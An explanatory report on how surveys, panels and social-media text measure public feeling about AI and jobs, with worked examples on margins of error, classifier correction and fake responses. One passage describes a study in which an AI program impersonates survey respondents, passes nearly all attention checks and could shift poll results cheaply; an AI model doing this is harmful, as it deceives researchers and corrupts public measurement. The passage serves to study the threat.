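The Soufan Center (2025), a security research organisation, found that one of the most common themes in online opposition to data centres was the call to destroy them before they destroyed people's livelihoods. It suggested that the perceived effect of AI on jobs could matter more than the real effect and might come to drive violence. But such posts are at most evidence of radicalisation of opinion.

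Researchers disagree about whether the incidents form a pattern. The Counter Extremism Project points out that the two American cases do not by themselves establish a unified movement. Lubrano sees the recent attacks as signs of a broader rise in extremism that has gone on quietly for years. He may be right, but he also says nobody has compiled a comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks. Without one, it is hard to know whether attacks have become more common or only more noticeable.

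Changes in how researchers label attacks could create an apparent trend. Lubrano notes that they have often classed even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. If they now label new attacks "anti-technology" but leave older ones under other headings, the number of anti-technology attacks will appear to rise even if the violence has not changed. The same problem affects any attempt to place 2026 in a longer history. McCabe (2026) attempted this for CSIS in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* by examining how earlier terrorist causes had emerged.

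Protest counts would be an even worse measure of extremism, because much of the opposition to data centres has been peaceful, and people who attend planning meetings or campaign for regulation are taking part in ordinary politics. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage and Lubrano, who both study anti-technology violence, told The National (2026) that such people should not be equated with extremists. Veilleux-Lepage said technology executives had too often treated regulation as a concession to extremism. Lubrano argues that dismissing or repressing legitimate concerns could add to the grievances that extremists exploit.

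## How well can repeated surveys measure a change in public feeling?

Attacks are too rare to show whether a country's mood has changed, but pollsters can ask thousands of people how they feel and repeat the survey a year later. If they keep the question and method the same, they can reliably detect a change of several points in an average or a percentage. They are much worse at measuring the small share of people with extreme views. Unless they go back to the same people, they also can't tell who changed their mind.

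### What a feeling thermometer records

A voter who rates her own party 75 on the feeling thermometer and the other party 35 has an affective polarisation score of 75 − 35 = 40. Subtracting one rating from the other helps correct for people who rate everything warmly.

The score can fall even when people haven't warmed to the other party, as the American figures for 2012 to 2016 showed. This voter's score would drop from 40 to 30 if her rating of her own party fell from 75 to 65, or if her rating of the other party rose from 35 to 45.

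A polarisation score can fall because people like their own party less or because they like the other party more. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects in an experiment with 1,983 American partisans. Each participant discussed a political issue with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one of the parties. The average score beforehand was 47.5. Compared with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion, those who met a disagreeing member of their own party ended up 3.1 points less polarised, mainly because they liked their own party less. Those who met an agreeing member of the other party ended up 5.3 points less polarised, and 4.3 of those points came from greater warmth towards the other party. The score alone would show both results only as a fall in polarisation, so it is worth publishing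 the ratings of each party as well.

The average score also hides how the scores are distributed. The table shows three invented groups of ten voters.

| Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Share at 70 or above | Share who prefer their own party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 40 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Five at 20, five at 60 | 40 | 20 | 0% | 100% |
| Eight at 30, two at 80 | 40 | 20 | 20% | 100% |

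All three groups have the same average. The standard deviation distinguishes the united group from the other two, but only the share in the tail distinguishes those two from each other. A yes-or-no question, such as whether people prefer their own party, would get 100 per cent "yes" every time.

A survey of ordinary size cannot measure a very small tail precisely. Even if the extreme share nearly doubled, as in the earlier bell-curve example, a survey of 1,500 people would include about four extremists instead of two, and chance could easily produce the same difference.

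### Joining questions from different years

Pollsters rarely ask the same question every year for decades. The political scientist James Stimson developed the dyad-ratios method, which builds a long series from different questions by comparing each question's results only with earlier results for the same question. He used it in *Public Opinion in America* (1991) to measure what he called the public mood, meaning Americans' general leaning towards more or less government.

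Suppose 50 per cent of people answer yes to question A in the first year and 55 per cent in the second, after which pollsters drop it. For question B, 40 per cent answer yes in the second year and 44 per cent in the third. The share answering yes grew by a factor of 1.1 for both questions (55/50 and 44/40). An index that starts at 100 in the first year therefore rises to 110 in the second and 121 in the third, even though pollsters didn't ask either question in both the first year and the third.

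With real data, Stimson averages the ratios from many questions and gives more weight to questions whose ratios tend to move with the rest. The calculation runs forwards and backwards through time, because the choice of starting year would otherwise affect the result.

The method assumes that each question keeps its meaning over the years and that one common mood drives the answers to all of them. It also treats equal proportional changes as equal changes in mood, which is harder to defend. A rise from 10 to 15 per cent counts as 50 per cent growth and a rise from 50 to 55 per cent counts as 10 per cent growth, although both are a net change of 5 people in every hundred.

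The result can even depend on whether the researcher counts support or opposition. If everyone who doesn't support a policy opposes it, opposition in the example falls from 50 to 45 per cent on question A and from 60 to 56 per cent on question B. An index of opposition therefore goes from 100 to 90 to 84. Applied to the original 50 per cent, the support index puts final support at 60.5 per cent, while the opposition index puts it at 58 per cent. The discrepancy is small here but could grow over a long chain of questions. McGann (2014) proposed an alternative that starts from a model of how individuals answer each question.

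Durr (1993) used Stimson's index in *What Moves Policy Sentiment?* and found that Americans became more supportive of liberal policies when they expected the economy to do well. This is some evidence against the idea that hardship makes most people want more redistribution. But the index measures the average policy preference, not how angry people are or how widely their views differ.

### Did people change, or did the sample?

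A survey average can change through conversion, in which people change their minds, or through a composition effect, in which the mix of people changes. Suppose one group averages 40 on a scale of discontent and another averages 60. If the groups are equal in size, the overall average is 50. If the more discontented group grows to 60% of the population, the average rises to 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52, although nobody has become more discontented. If everyone also becomes 1 point more discontented, the average reaches 53, with 2 points of the rise from composition and 1 from conversion.

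Over decades, the mix of people who answer a survey changes because people die, come of age and migrate. Over a few weeks, it changes mostly because different people agree to answer. Suppose half the people in a country are angry, and 6 per cent of angry people and 8 per cent of contented people respond to a monthly survey. About 43 per cent of the respondents are then angry. If infuriating news swaps the two response rates without changing anyone's feelings, about 57 per cent of the next month's respondents are angry, and the pollster reports a 14-point rise in anger.

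In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) found that events in the 2012 American presidential campaign also changed who answered surveys more than they changed how people intended to vote. Adjusting for age, sex and other demographic characteristics wasn't enough to correct the polls, but adding party, ideology and past vote to the adjustment seemed to remove the problem.

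A repeated cross-section, in which a pollster draws a new sample each time, cannot show how individuals change. That requires a panel, which interviews the same people again. Suppose the share of people holding a view rises from 56 to 70 per cent. In that time, 14 per cent of people could have adopted the view while nobody dropped it, or 44 per cent could have adopted it while 30 per cent dropped it. Opinion is far more settled in the first case, but two separate samples would give the same result in both.

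Panels also measure change more precisely because lasting differences between people cancel out. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), for example, interviewed the same 1,241 American adults about AI in February–March and June–July 2026. Two separate random samples of that size would measure a change in an evenly divided opinion to within about 3.9 percentage points. Assuming, for illustration, a correlation of 0.7 between people's first and second answers, a panel would measure it to within about 2.2 points.

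A drawback of panels is that people drop out. The Annenberg panel kept 93 per cent of its members between those two waves, which is very good, but a panel that lost 7 per cent at each of ten further waves would keep only 48 per cent. If the angriest people left first, the country would seem to calm down. Repeated interviews may also make people think more about politics. Many panels recruit some new members at every wave so researchers can compare them with longer-standing members.

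Surveying the same people again can also show that a change didn't last. Kim and colleagues re-contacted 82 per cent of their participants at least four weeks later, and the differences in affective polarisation had disappeared.

### The rise in fear for jobs

The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025, 2026). Both times, interviewers telephoned randomly chosen landlines and mobile phones and asked whether AI would probably mean fewer job opportunities, more, or about the same number. The 2026 poll's trend table shows that the wording stayed the same.

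| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| More job opportunities | 13% | 7% |
| Not much difference | 24% | 18% |
| Don't know or no answer | 7% | 5% |
| Adults interviewed | 1,562 | 1,397 |

For two simple random samples, the standard error of the change is

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 1,562 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 1,397) = 0.0176, or about 1.8 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95 per cent margin, 3.4 points. But pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to make the sample resemble the population, and this makes the results less precise, a loss called the design effect. The 2026 poll had a stated margin of 3.3 points including the design effect, compared with 2.6 for a simple random sample of the same size. The square of the ratio between these margins gives a design effect of about 1.6, which means the poll was as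 precise as a simple random sample of about 880 people.

The 2025 margin of error, 2.5 points, is what a simple random sample would give, so it evidently omits the design effect. If the design effect was the same in both years, the margin on the change is 4.3 points, and the true rise was probably between about 10 and 18 points. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A different mix of parties or generations can't explain the rise either. In 2025 the most pessimistic party group was the Democrats, at 65 per cent, and the most pessimistic generations were Generation Z and the millennials, at 61 per cent each, so no mix of these groups could have produced the 70 per cent found in 2026. The more worried people within each group might have become more likely to answer the phone, but this would have had to happen in every party and generation at once. In 2025, but not in 2026, interviewers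 asked just before this question whether people were comfortable with AI screening job applications, loans and insurance claims. That might have made people more worried about AI in 2025, in which case the true rise was larger than the survey measured.

These polls are good evidence that Americans became more pessimistic about jobs, but they aren't evidence that Americans became more polarised. The share expecting fewer opportunities rose by 10 points among Republicans, 13 among Democrats and 16 among independents. The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 14 to 17 points, but if each poll included about 400 people from each party, the margin of error on that 3-point change would be at least 9 points. Overall agreement also increased, as the chance that two randomly chosen Americans would give the same answer rose from 39 to 53 per cent.

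The question also did not measure anger. A person can expect AI to reduce jobs but feel resigned to it, or expect to retire first. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* cites more direct evidence from a Gallup survey of young people, in which the share of Generation Z workers who were angry about AI rose by nine percentage points between 2025 and 2026, to 31 per cent. Even so, people can be angry about a technology without wanting to tear the system down.

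Quinnipiac's question about people's own jobs shows more, because it had four possible answers. Among employed people, the share who were very concerned that AI might make their job obsolete rose from 6 to 10 per cent, and the share who were somewhat concerned rose from 15 to 20 per cent. With the answers scored from 1 (not concerned at all) to 4 (very concerned), the average rose from 1.71 to 1.92 and the variance from 0.87 to 1.08.

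Even so, the spread was almost bound to grow, since about half of workers were still at the bottom of the scale. The parties also seem to have converged. Republicans' concern about their own jobs rose from 16 to 26 per cent while Democrats' fell from 31 to 24, though these figures are rough because the groups are small.

### Where the comparison starts

Americans may have been unusually optimistic about AI in April 2025. The share who told Gallup (2026) that AI does more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. The 2026 figure is well above that for 2025 but almost the same as that for 2023, so the apparent trend depends on the starting year. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share concerned about their own jobs also dipped, from 24 per cent in 2023 to 21 per cent in 2025, but then rose past its 2023 level to 30 per cent in 2026.

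General concern about AI barely changed in another long series. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both August 2023 and June 2026, and the figure stayed between 50 and 52 per cent throughout that period. It had risen by 14 points in the eight months before August 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. In June 2026, 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, almost the same as in Quinnipiac's March poll. Americans therefore seem to have become more pessimistic about jobs but not more worried about AI on balance.

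Quinnipiac's measure of general feeling may also have levelled off. The share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026, and was 53 per cent in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published that September. Part of the earlier rise came from people making up their minds. Among those who gave an opinion, the share rose by 8 points rather than 11, from 54 to 62 per cent.

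### Asking eleven people every day

More frequent surveys make it easier to see when a change began. Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, describes a system that automatically surveys 11 American adults a day through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The system publishes the anonymous answers as they arrive. Respondents say how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and Jones converts their answers to a scale from −3 to +3. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had taken part.

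Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days, in spring 2024, to 0.46 in the last 30. Jones gives a margin of about 0.05 for each average, which looks too small. Other results in the paper imply that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.64, so an average of 330 people's answers should have a margin of about 0.18. The fall of 0.53 is still well outside its own margin of about 0.25. A single day's average could be wrong by almost a whole point, so the series is useful only when researchers combine many days.

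Jones estimates that support rose by about 0.41 points a year until 18 April 2025 and then fell by about 0.98 a year. The date of the turning point is uncertain by more than a month either way, but it is close to Quinnipiac's first poll, conducted from 3 to 7 April. This supports the suspicion that Quinnipiac happened to start near a high point, which two annual polls could not have shown.

The average respondent still mildly supported AI development in May 2026, when about seven in ten Americans expected it to reduce jobs, so many people evidently hold both views. Jones also found a growing party divide, with Republicans more supportive than Democrats from December 2024 onwards. Quinnipiac found the parties moving the same way on jobs, so whether AI looks polarising depends partly on which question people answer.

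Jones's respondents are volunteers from a website, and only about 5 per cent of them are 65 or over, compared with more than a fifth of American adults. This age skew affects the measured level of support more than the direction of change, as long as the website keeps attracting the same kinds of people. It matters more if older people's views are changing differently, and Jones found that support fell faster among the young.

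### Keeping a long series comparable

Even a small change in a question's wording can look like a change in public mood. Marist Poll's *AI Use, September 2025* (2025) reports that 67 per cent of Americans said in July 2025 that AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. Marist offered only two answers, while Quinnipiac also let people say that AI would not make much difference, which 24 per cent of them did in April 2025. If both pollsters' figures went on the same chart, fear would seem to jump from 56 to 67 per cent in three months and then almost stop rising. A pollster who has to change a question can measure the effect of the wording by asking a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new one, then comparing the results.

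The method of interviewing also affects the results. In an experiment for *From Telephone to the Web* (2015), Pew randomly assigned members of a panel to answer by phone or online. On the phone, 62 per cent said they were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 44 per cent online. People apparently give more positive answers to an interviewer. A survey that switches from phone to web may therefore show a fall in satisfaction even if people feel the same as before.

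The University of Michigan's consumer survey, whose sentiment index goes back to the 1950s, moved from phone to web between April and July 2024. The economists Ryan Cummings and Ernie Tedeschi estimated that the switch lowered the index by about 9 points, or more than a tenth. The university publishes the old and new figures as one continuous series. If Cummings and Tedeschi are right, anyone who used the index to compare economic stress before and after the switch would mistake the effect of the new method for added distress.

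Michigan used both methods side by side during the transition, which is the standard remedy. Suppose the phone version gives 79 and the web version 70 in the same month. If the web version later gives 72, the equivalent phone figure is 81, so sentiment has risen by 2 points rather than fallen by 7. This works only if the gap between the methods stays constant, and it may not, because people who are angry about the economy may be especially inclined to soften their answers on the phone.

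Few national polls now rely on interviewers alone. For a poll in March 2026, Marist Poll's *Methodology* (2026) lists 208 adults reached by phone, 615 by text message and 768 online. If that mix changes from year to year, the results may shift even when public feeling has not. Quinnipiac's results come from phone interviews, but Quinnipiac University Poll's *Participant Privacy Policy* also allows for web surveys by text message, so its future figures could need correcting for a change in method too.

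Response rates are low even in careful surveys. For a July 2026 poll, AP-NORC (2026) recruited from a panel that 24.9 per cent of invited households had joined, and 29.7 per cent of the members it approached completed the survey. Multiplying the two gives an overall response rate of 7.4 per cent. A low rate leaves more room for the kind of error that misled pollsters in 2012, though it doesn't in itself make a survey wrong.

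The Pew Research Center (2026) gets a much better response from its annual reference survey. It writes to a random sample of addresses, inviting people to answer online, then sends a paper questionnaire to those who haven't replied. Between January and June 2026, 5,511 people took part, a response rate of 30 per cent, and almost half of them answered on paper. Such a survey is slow and expensive, but other pollsters can use it to correct theirs. *Strength In Numbers/Verasight Monthly U.S. Politics Poll, February 2026 Wave* (Morris, 2026) adjusts a three-day online poll to match the 2024 presidential vote and a three-year average of the party loyalties that Pew found.

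This kind of adjustment worked for Gelman and colleagues, but if a shock really did make people abandon their party within a few months, weighting the sample to a three-year average would hide part of the change. Weighting to past vote is safer because past vote can't change, although people sometimes misremember it.

### Answers that don't reflect feelings

Party loyalty may also affect people's answers. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, Republicans in the Michigan survey became more optimistic about the economy and Democrats more pessimistic, although Trump had not yet taken office. Some of this change may have been sincere, since they expected different policies, and some may have been a way of showing support for their party. The change in support for AI that Jones found came at about the same time, and Jones suggests that people may support powerful technologies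 more when their own party is in power.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found that the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions shrank sharply when people earned small payments for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know. Researchers can't pay people for correctly reporting how angry they are, so for feelings it makes more sense to report each party's trend separately and check whether behaviour changed too. If only the president's opponents report more economic stress, but they go on spending as before, the stress may be mostly political.

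Careless answers are a particular problem when surveys measure views that few people hold. Published estimates of the share of Americans who supported political violence ranged from 8 to 40 per cent. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) showed in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* that much of this apparent support came from vague questions and inattentive respondents. With clearer questions and a correction for inattention, their median estimate was 2.9 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent in earlier work. A rise in the number of inattentive respondents could therefore look like radicalisation.

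AI can now imitate an attentive survey respondent. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built a program that fills in online questionnaires as a fictional person and keeps a record of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 election.

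Fake respondents could distort the measured share of people with extreme views far more than the average view. Suppose 10 people in a survey of 1,000 support violence, and someone adds 20 fake respondents who all say they do too. The share supporting violence rises from 1 per cent to 2.9 per cent (30 of 1,020). If the real average on a 0-to-10 scale of discontent is 5, the same 20 fakes would raise the measured average only to 5.1, even if they all answered 10.

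Surveys of paid volunteers who sign up online, such as Jones's, are the most exposed to fake answers, because one operator can run many accounts. Recruiting by post, where each invitation goes to a real address, and interviewing in person both make this much harder, but neither stops a real person from asking a chatbot to fill in the form. If fake answers became common, they would also undermine measures based on social media posts, because researchers often check those measures against surveys.

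## Can social media and news text measure public feeling?

Social media text can track short-term changes in a population's average mood surprisingly well. It is much less reliable for measuring how many people are angry, how divided they are, or whether either has changed over ten years.

Researchers turned to text because it can fill gaps in survey records. A pollster can't go back and ask people how they felt the week before Lehman Brothers collapsed, but many people wrote something down at the time, and newspaper archives reach back much further. People also post every day without being asked, so question wording can't bias what they say. Text was also cheap, whereas a telephone poll of a thousand people easily cost tens of thousands of dollars, as O’Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010) noted in *From Tweets to Polls*.

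### Counting happy and unhappy words

O'Connor and colleagues analysed a billion Twitter messages from 2008 and 2009 using a list of about 2,800 positive and negative words. To measure feeling about the economy, they took each day's messages containing the word "jobs" and divided the number with a positive word by the number with a negative one. A day with 300 messages containing a positive word and 200 containing a negative one would score 1.5. The daily scores fluctuated, so the researchers averaged them over 15 days before comparing them with polls.

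| Word in the messages | Poll | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| jobs | Gallup's index of economic confidence | 0.73 |
| job | Gallup's index of economic confidence | 0.10 |
| economy | Gallup's index of economic confidence | 0.07 |
| obama | Approval of Barack Obama as president, 2009 | 0.73 |
| obama | Support for Obama before the 2008 election | −0.08 |

The result for "jobs" is less convincing because "job" failed. Someone who tried several words and published only the best result would greatly overstate how well the method works. The match with Obama's approval is also less impressive than it looks, because both series fell for most of 2009.

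The messages also added almost nothing to forecasts based on past polls. Forecasts of Gallup's index a month ahead had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual figures using past polls alone, and 0.81 with the messages added. During the election, the number of messages mentioning John McCain rose and fell with support for Obama, his opponent (a correlation of 0.74). O'Connor and colleagues suggest that both names appeared more often when there was election news, most of which was good for Obama.

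The Hedonometer, which Peter Dodds, Chris Danforth and colleagues developed at the University of Vermont, uses finer scores. It gives each of about 10,000 common words a happiness rating from 1 to 9 and averages the ratings of the words people use, rather than asking volunteers and paid raters about whole messages. A text with three words rated 8 and two rated 3 would score (3 × 8 + 2 × 3)/5 = 6. Cody, Reagan and colleagues (2016), from the same group, point out that many Twitter studies never compare their results with polls, which leaves their conclusions open to interpretation.

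Word lists ignore context. The list that O'Connor and colleagues used counted "will" as a positive word because of the noun, so thousands of messages were scored as positive for using the verb. A trained classifier can do better. People label a few thousand posts as angry or not, and a program learns which patterns of words go with each label. It might learn, for example, to label "great, more layoffs" as angry despite the word "great".

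Errors on single posts cancel out over a large number of them only if the program wrongly flags as many posts as it misses. O'Connor and colleagues expected the errors to cancel, but there is no general reason why the two kinds of error should be equally common.

### How a doubling of anger can look like a small rise

Suppose a classifier catches 80 per cent of angry posts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. Suppose also that the true share of angry posts doubles from 5 to 10 per cent.

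| Of every 1,000 posts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Angry posts | 50 | 100 |
| Angry posts flagged (80%) | 40 | 80 |
| Other posts flagged (10%) | 95 | 90 |
| All posts flagged | 135 | 170 |

When the true share of angry posts doubles, the reported share rises only from 13.5 to 17 per cent, or by about a quarter. Most of the posts flagged as angry are actually calm, because calm posts far outnumber angry ones and some are misclassified.

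If researchers know both error rates, they can work backwards. The reported share is made up of the angry posts that the classifier catches and the other posts that it wrongly flags:

reported share = true-positive rate × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

In the example, (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05 and (0.17 − 0.10)/0.70 = 0.10, which are the right answers.

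The correction depends on accurate error rates. Suppose researchers estimated the false-positive rate of 10 per cent from 200 hand-labelled posts, so that the real rate could easily be 6 or 14 per cent. With a reported share of 13.5 per cent, the corrected share would be about 10 per cent if the rate were 6 per cent, and −0.8 per cent, which is impossible, if it were 14. The estimated change is much less affected, at between 4.7 and 5.3 percentage points, close to the true 5, because the same mistake affects both years.

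That advantage disappears if the error rates change. If the false-positive rate rose from 10 to 13.7 per cent, perhaps because of a new kind of joke, the reported share would rise from 13.5 to 17 per cent even if anger had not increased. The formula also fails if the classifier flags angry and calm posts at the same rate, because it would then divide by zero.

### Language models as annotators

Many researchers now have a language model label the text, so they don't need to train a classifier. Gilardi and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT could outperform paid online workers at labelling some political texts. But *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models on tweets that people had already labelled, and found large errors. In one set, 43 per cent of the tweets were hateful. The last column of the table shows the share of tweets each model would label hateful if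 the true share were 20 per cent and its error rates stayed the same.

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets flagged | Reported share (true share 43%) | Reported share if true share were 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 33% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% | 67% |
| Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 61% |

Zephyr's total was exactly right only because its false positives and false negatives happened to cancel out. If hate speech fell by more than half, Zephyr would show a fall of only about a quarter. A researcher who replaced Zephyr with Mistral partway through a study would see the measured rate of hate speech jump from 43 to 75 per cent, even though only the model had changed.

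The models also made people look more moderate than they were. In a set of tweets about abortion, 67.5 per cent opposed it, but models given plain instructions labelled only 28 to 44 per cent as opposed and too many as neutral. Rewording the instructions did not reliably help. Such errors are a particular problem for research on polarisation because they could hide a growing divide.

These three models are far behind the best available in 2026, which may well make fewer mistakes. But even a false-positive rate of 1 per cent matters when the posts of interest are rarer than that. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that even experienced researchers often underestimate how much labelling errors affect later analyses.

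### Estimating the share without labelling every post

Social scientists usually want to know what share of documents belongs to a category, not the right label for each one. Hopkins and King therefore estimate that share directly in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (2010).

Their method starts with a set of posts that people have labelled by hand. Suppose the word "rigged" appears in 40 per cent of the angry posts in this set and 5 per cent of the others. If it appears in 12 per cent of all new posts, and *p* is the share of new posts that are angry, then

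0.12 = 0.40*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.07/0.35 = 20 per cent.

With only one word, this calculation is the same as the correction for classifier errors. The full method uses many combinations of words at once and finds the shares that best fit all of them. The hand-labelled set doesn't need to contain the same share of angry posts as the new posts, which is useful when researchers expect that share to change.

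The method requires angry and calm people to keep using words as they did in the labelled set. If jokes raised the share of calm posts containing "rigged" from 5 to 10 per cent, the word would appear in 16 per cent of all posts. The method would then estimate that 31 per cent of posts were angry, when the true share was still 20 per cent. *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* acknowledges this weakness and offers a revised version, which performed substantially better across 73 data sets.

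Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, works better when language changes. A machine labels every post, and people label a small random sample of the same posts. Researchers then use the difference between the two sets of labels in the sample to correct the overall figure. Suppose the machine labels 13.5 per cent of 100,000 posts as angry. In a random sample of 1,000 of the 100,000 posts, the machine labels 135 as angry, but people label only 50. The machine's figure is 8.5 percentage points too high, so the corrected share is 5 per cent. If people label a new sample each year, the correction accounts for changes in the machine's error rates.

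How much the classifier helps depends on its accuracy. In this example, the margin of error with the classifier is about 1.9 points, wider than the 1.4 points researchers would get from the 1,000 human labels alone. (A later version of the method avoids this by giving poor machine labels less weight.) If the classifier caught 95 per cent of angry posts and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the others, the margin would shrink to about 0.7 points. Researchers would need about 4,000 human labels to match that without the classifier.

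### Do the posts match how people feel?

Even perfect labels would show only what people wrote, which may differ from what they felt. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (Pellert, Metzler and colleagues, 2021) compares posts in the forum of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* with a mood survey on the newspaper's website. Readers reported their mood 268,128 times over 20 days in late 2020. The share who felt good each day had a correlation of 0.93 with the tone of the forum posts, and day-to-day changes also matched well.

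Tweets by Austrians matched less closely, with a correlation of 0.63 in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance. It rose to 0.90 after they included accounts with more followers and allowed Twitter to lag a day behind the survey, but they made those choices after seeing the data. The word list for negative emotions failed in the forum, with a correlation of just 0.03. Pellert and colleagues suspect that Austrians often complain in dialect, which the list doesn't cover. If so, the list would miss complaints that are needed to measure economic discontent.

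Garcia, Pellert and colleagues ran a longer test in the United Kingdom, reported in *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (2021). They compared 1.5 billion tweets with weekly YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people over two years. Men had written almost two-thirds of the tweets with an identifiable author gender, so the researchers gave men and women equal weight. They first analysed the data up to October 2020, then checked whether the same methods worked on the following months.

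| Feeling in the survey | Word list, up to October 2020 | Word list, afterwards | Classifier, up to October 2020 | Classifier, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Happy | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Most of these correlations are respectable. For comparison, Garcia and colleagues note that two weekly American polls on support for Joe Biden in 2020 had a correlation of only 0.66 with each other. Statements such as "I am stressed" and "I am frustrated" also followed the survey fairly well, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.7.

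Twitter users are not typical of the country, so the match between tweets and a national survey is surprising. They may match partly because people also tweet about the feelings of those around them. Tweets with sad words were 75 per cent more likely than other tweets to refer to a third person.

The two studies are good evidence that text can follow large, quick changes in average mood. Both took place largely during the COVID-19 pandemic, when moods changed a lot, and the match for fear weakened after the first shock. A recession that wore people down over several years might be much harder to detect. A high correlation also doesn't mean the size of a change is right, because an index that understated every change by half could still have a correlation of 1. Neither study tested whether text can measure how much feelings vary between people or how many people are at the extreme, and Garcia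 and colleagues say political opinion has proved harder to track than emotion.

David Garcia and the psychologist Bernard Rimé followed 62,114 Twitter users after the Paris attacks of November 2015. They found a burst of negative emotion in the users' tweets, then a rise in words related to solidarity that lasted for months. The rise was greater among people who had taken more part in the initial outpouring. These users may have been more sociable to begin with, and a terrorist attack gives people an outside enemy, which a recession doesn't. Still, a researcher who saw only the burst of negative words might have taken it for a sign of growing division.

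### Why a long series breaks

The number of messages on Twitter grew fifty-fold in 2008 and 2009. O'Connor and colleagues found that their Twitter sentiment scores matched consumer confidence much better from mid-2009, and suggest that earlier users were less like the general population. Changes in who is being measured, called composition effects, also occur in surveys, but survey researchers usually know their respondents' ages and education and can adjust for them.

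Platforms also change which posts people see. If a site starts promoting posts that get many angry replies, people who want an audience have a reason to write angrier posts. Anger on the site would rise even if the economy had not changed.

Sometimes researchers lose the data. Twitter, now X, ended free access in 2023, which cut off many academic projects. Old posts also disappear. Garcia and colleagues could count only tweets that still existed in July 2021, so anyone who repeated the count later would get a different set. Newspaper archives are more stable, but they record what editors chose to print. A newspaper that dismissed its business reporters might run fewer stories about layoffs, even during a recession.

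Fake accounts add posts that reflect nobody's feelings. In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200 accounts in a Chinese bot farm posting about American AI and energy policy. According to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026), Darren Linvill of Clemson University searched for them and found 59 with no engagement. A search for one of their hashtags produced 90 posts, all from January, whereas X's announcement about the bots had 3.2 million views. A simple count of posts would give each of those 90 the same weight as a post read by a million people.

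Meanwhile, real opposition was growing. Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn’t Create America’s Data-Center Revolt* (2026) cites a survey in which the share of Americans opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent between March and the summer. Some of the hostile posts were fake, but that does not justify dismissing them all.

Counting views or likes instead of posts gives less weight to bots that nobody reads, but people can buy fake views and likes. StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, found that manipulating engagement was cheap and that it could buy ready-made fake advertising accounts for Meta, TikTok and YouTube.

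AI has made fake and low-quality material much easier to produce. Down (2025) reports in *Going down the tubes* that when the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account, 104 of the first 500 videos the site recommended were low-quality and AI-generated.

AI-written posts could make a population look angrier or calmer even if nobody's feelings have changed. Suppose 10 per cent of the posts people write are angry. If AI-written advertisements and chatter, of which only 2 per cent are angry, grow from nothing to 30 per cent of all posts, the overall angry share falls to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 per cent. If the AI-written posts are instead political bait and half of them are angry, the share rises to 22 per cent. AI can also hide anger in posts by real people, because someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a furious message may post a polite one.

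### What a count of posts can show

*Memes > Doom* analysed about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos on AI from 2026 and found that videos embracing AI outnumbered those resisting it by about three to one. By contrast, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In Pew's survey, only 9 per cent of people were more excited than concerned about AI.

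The two results differ mainly because they measure different things. Memes and visual effects were the largest group of videos embracing AI, at 43 per cent, and someone who makes such a video may still fear losing a job to AI. Only 13 per cent of the videos resisting AI, or roughly 3 per cent of all the videos, were about job losses, although about seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. People post what is fun to watch, so a widespread worry may hardly appear in their videos.

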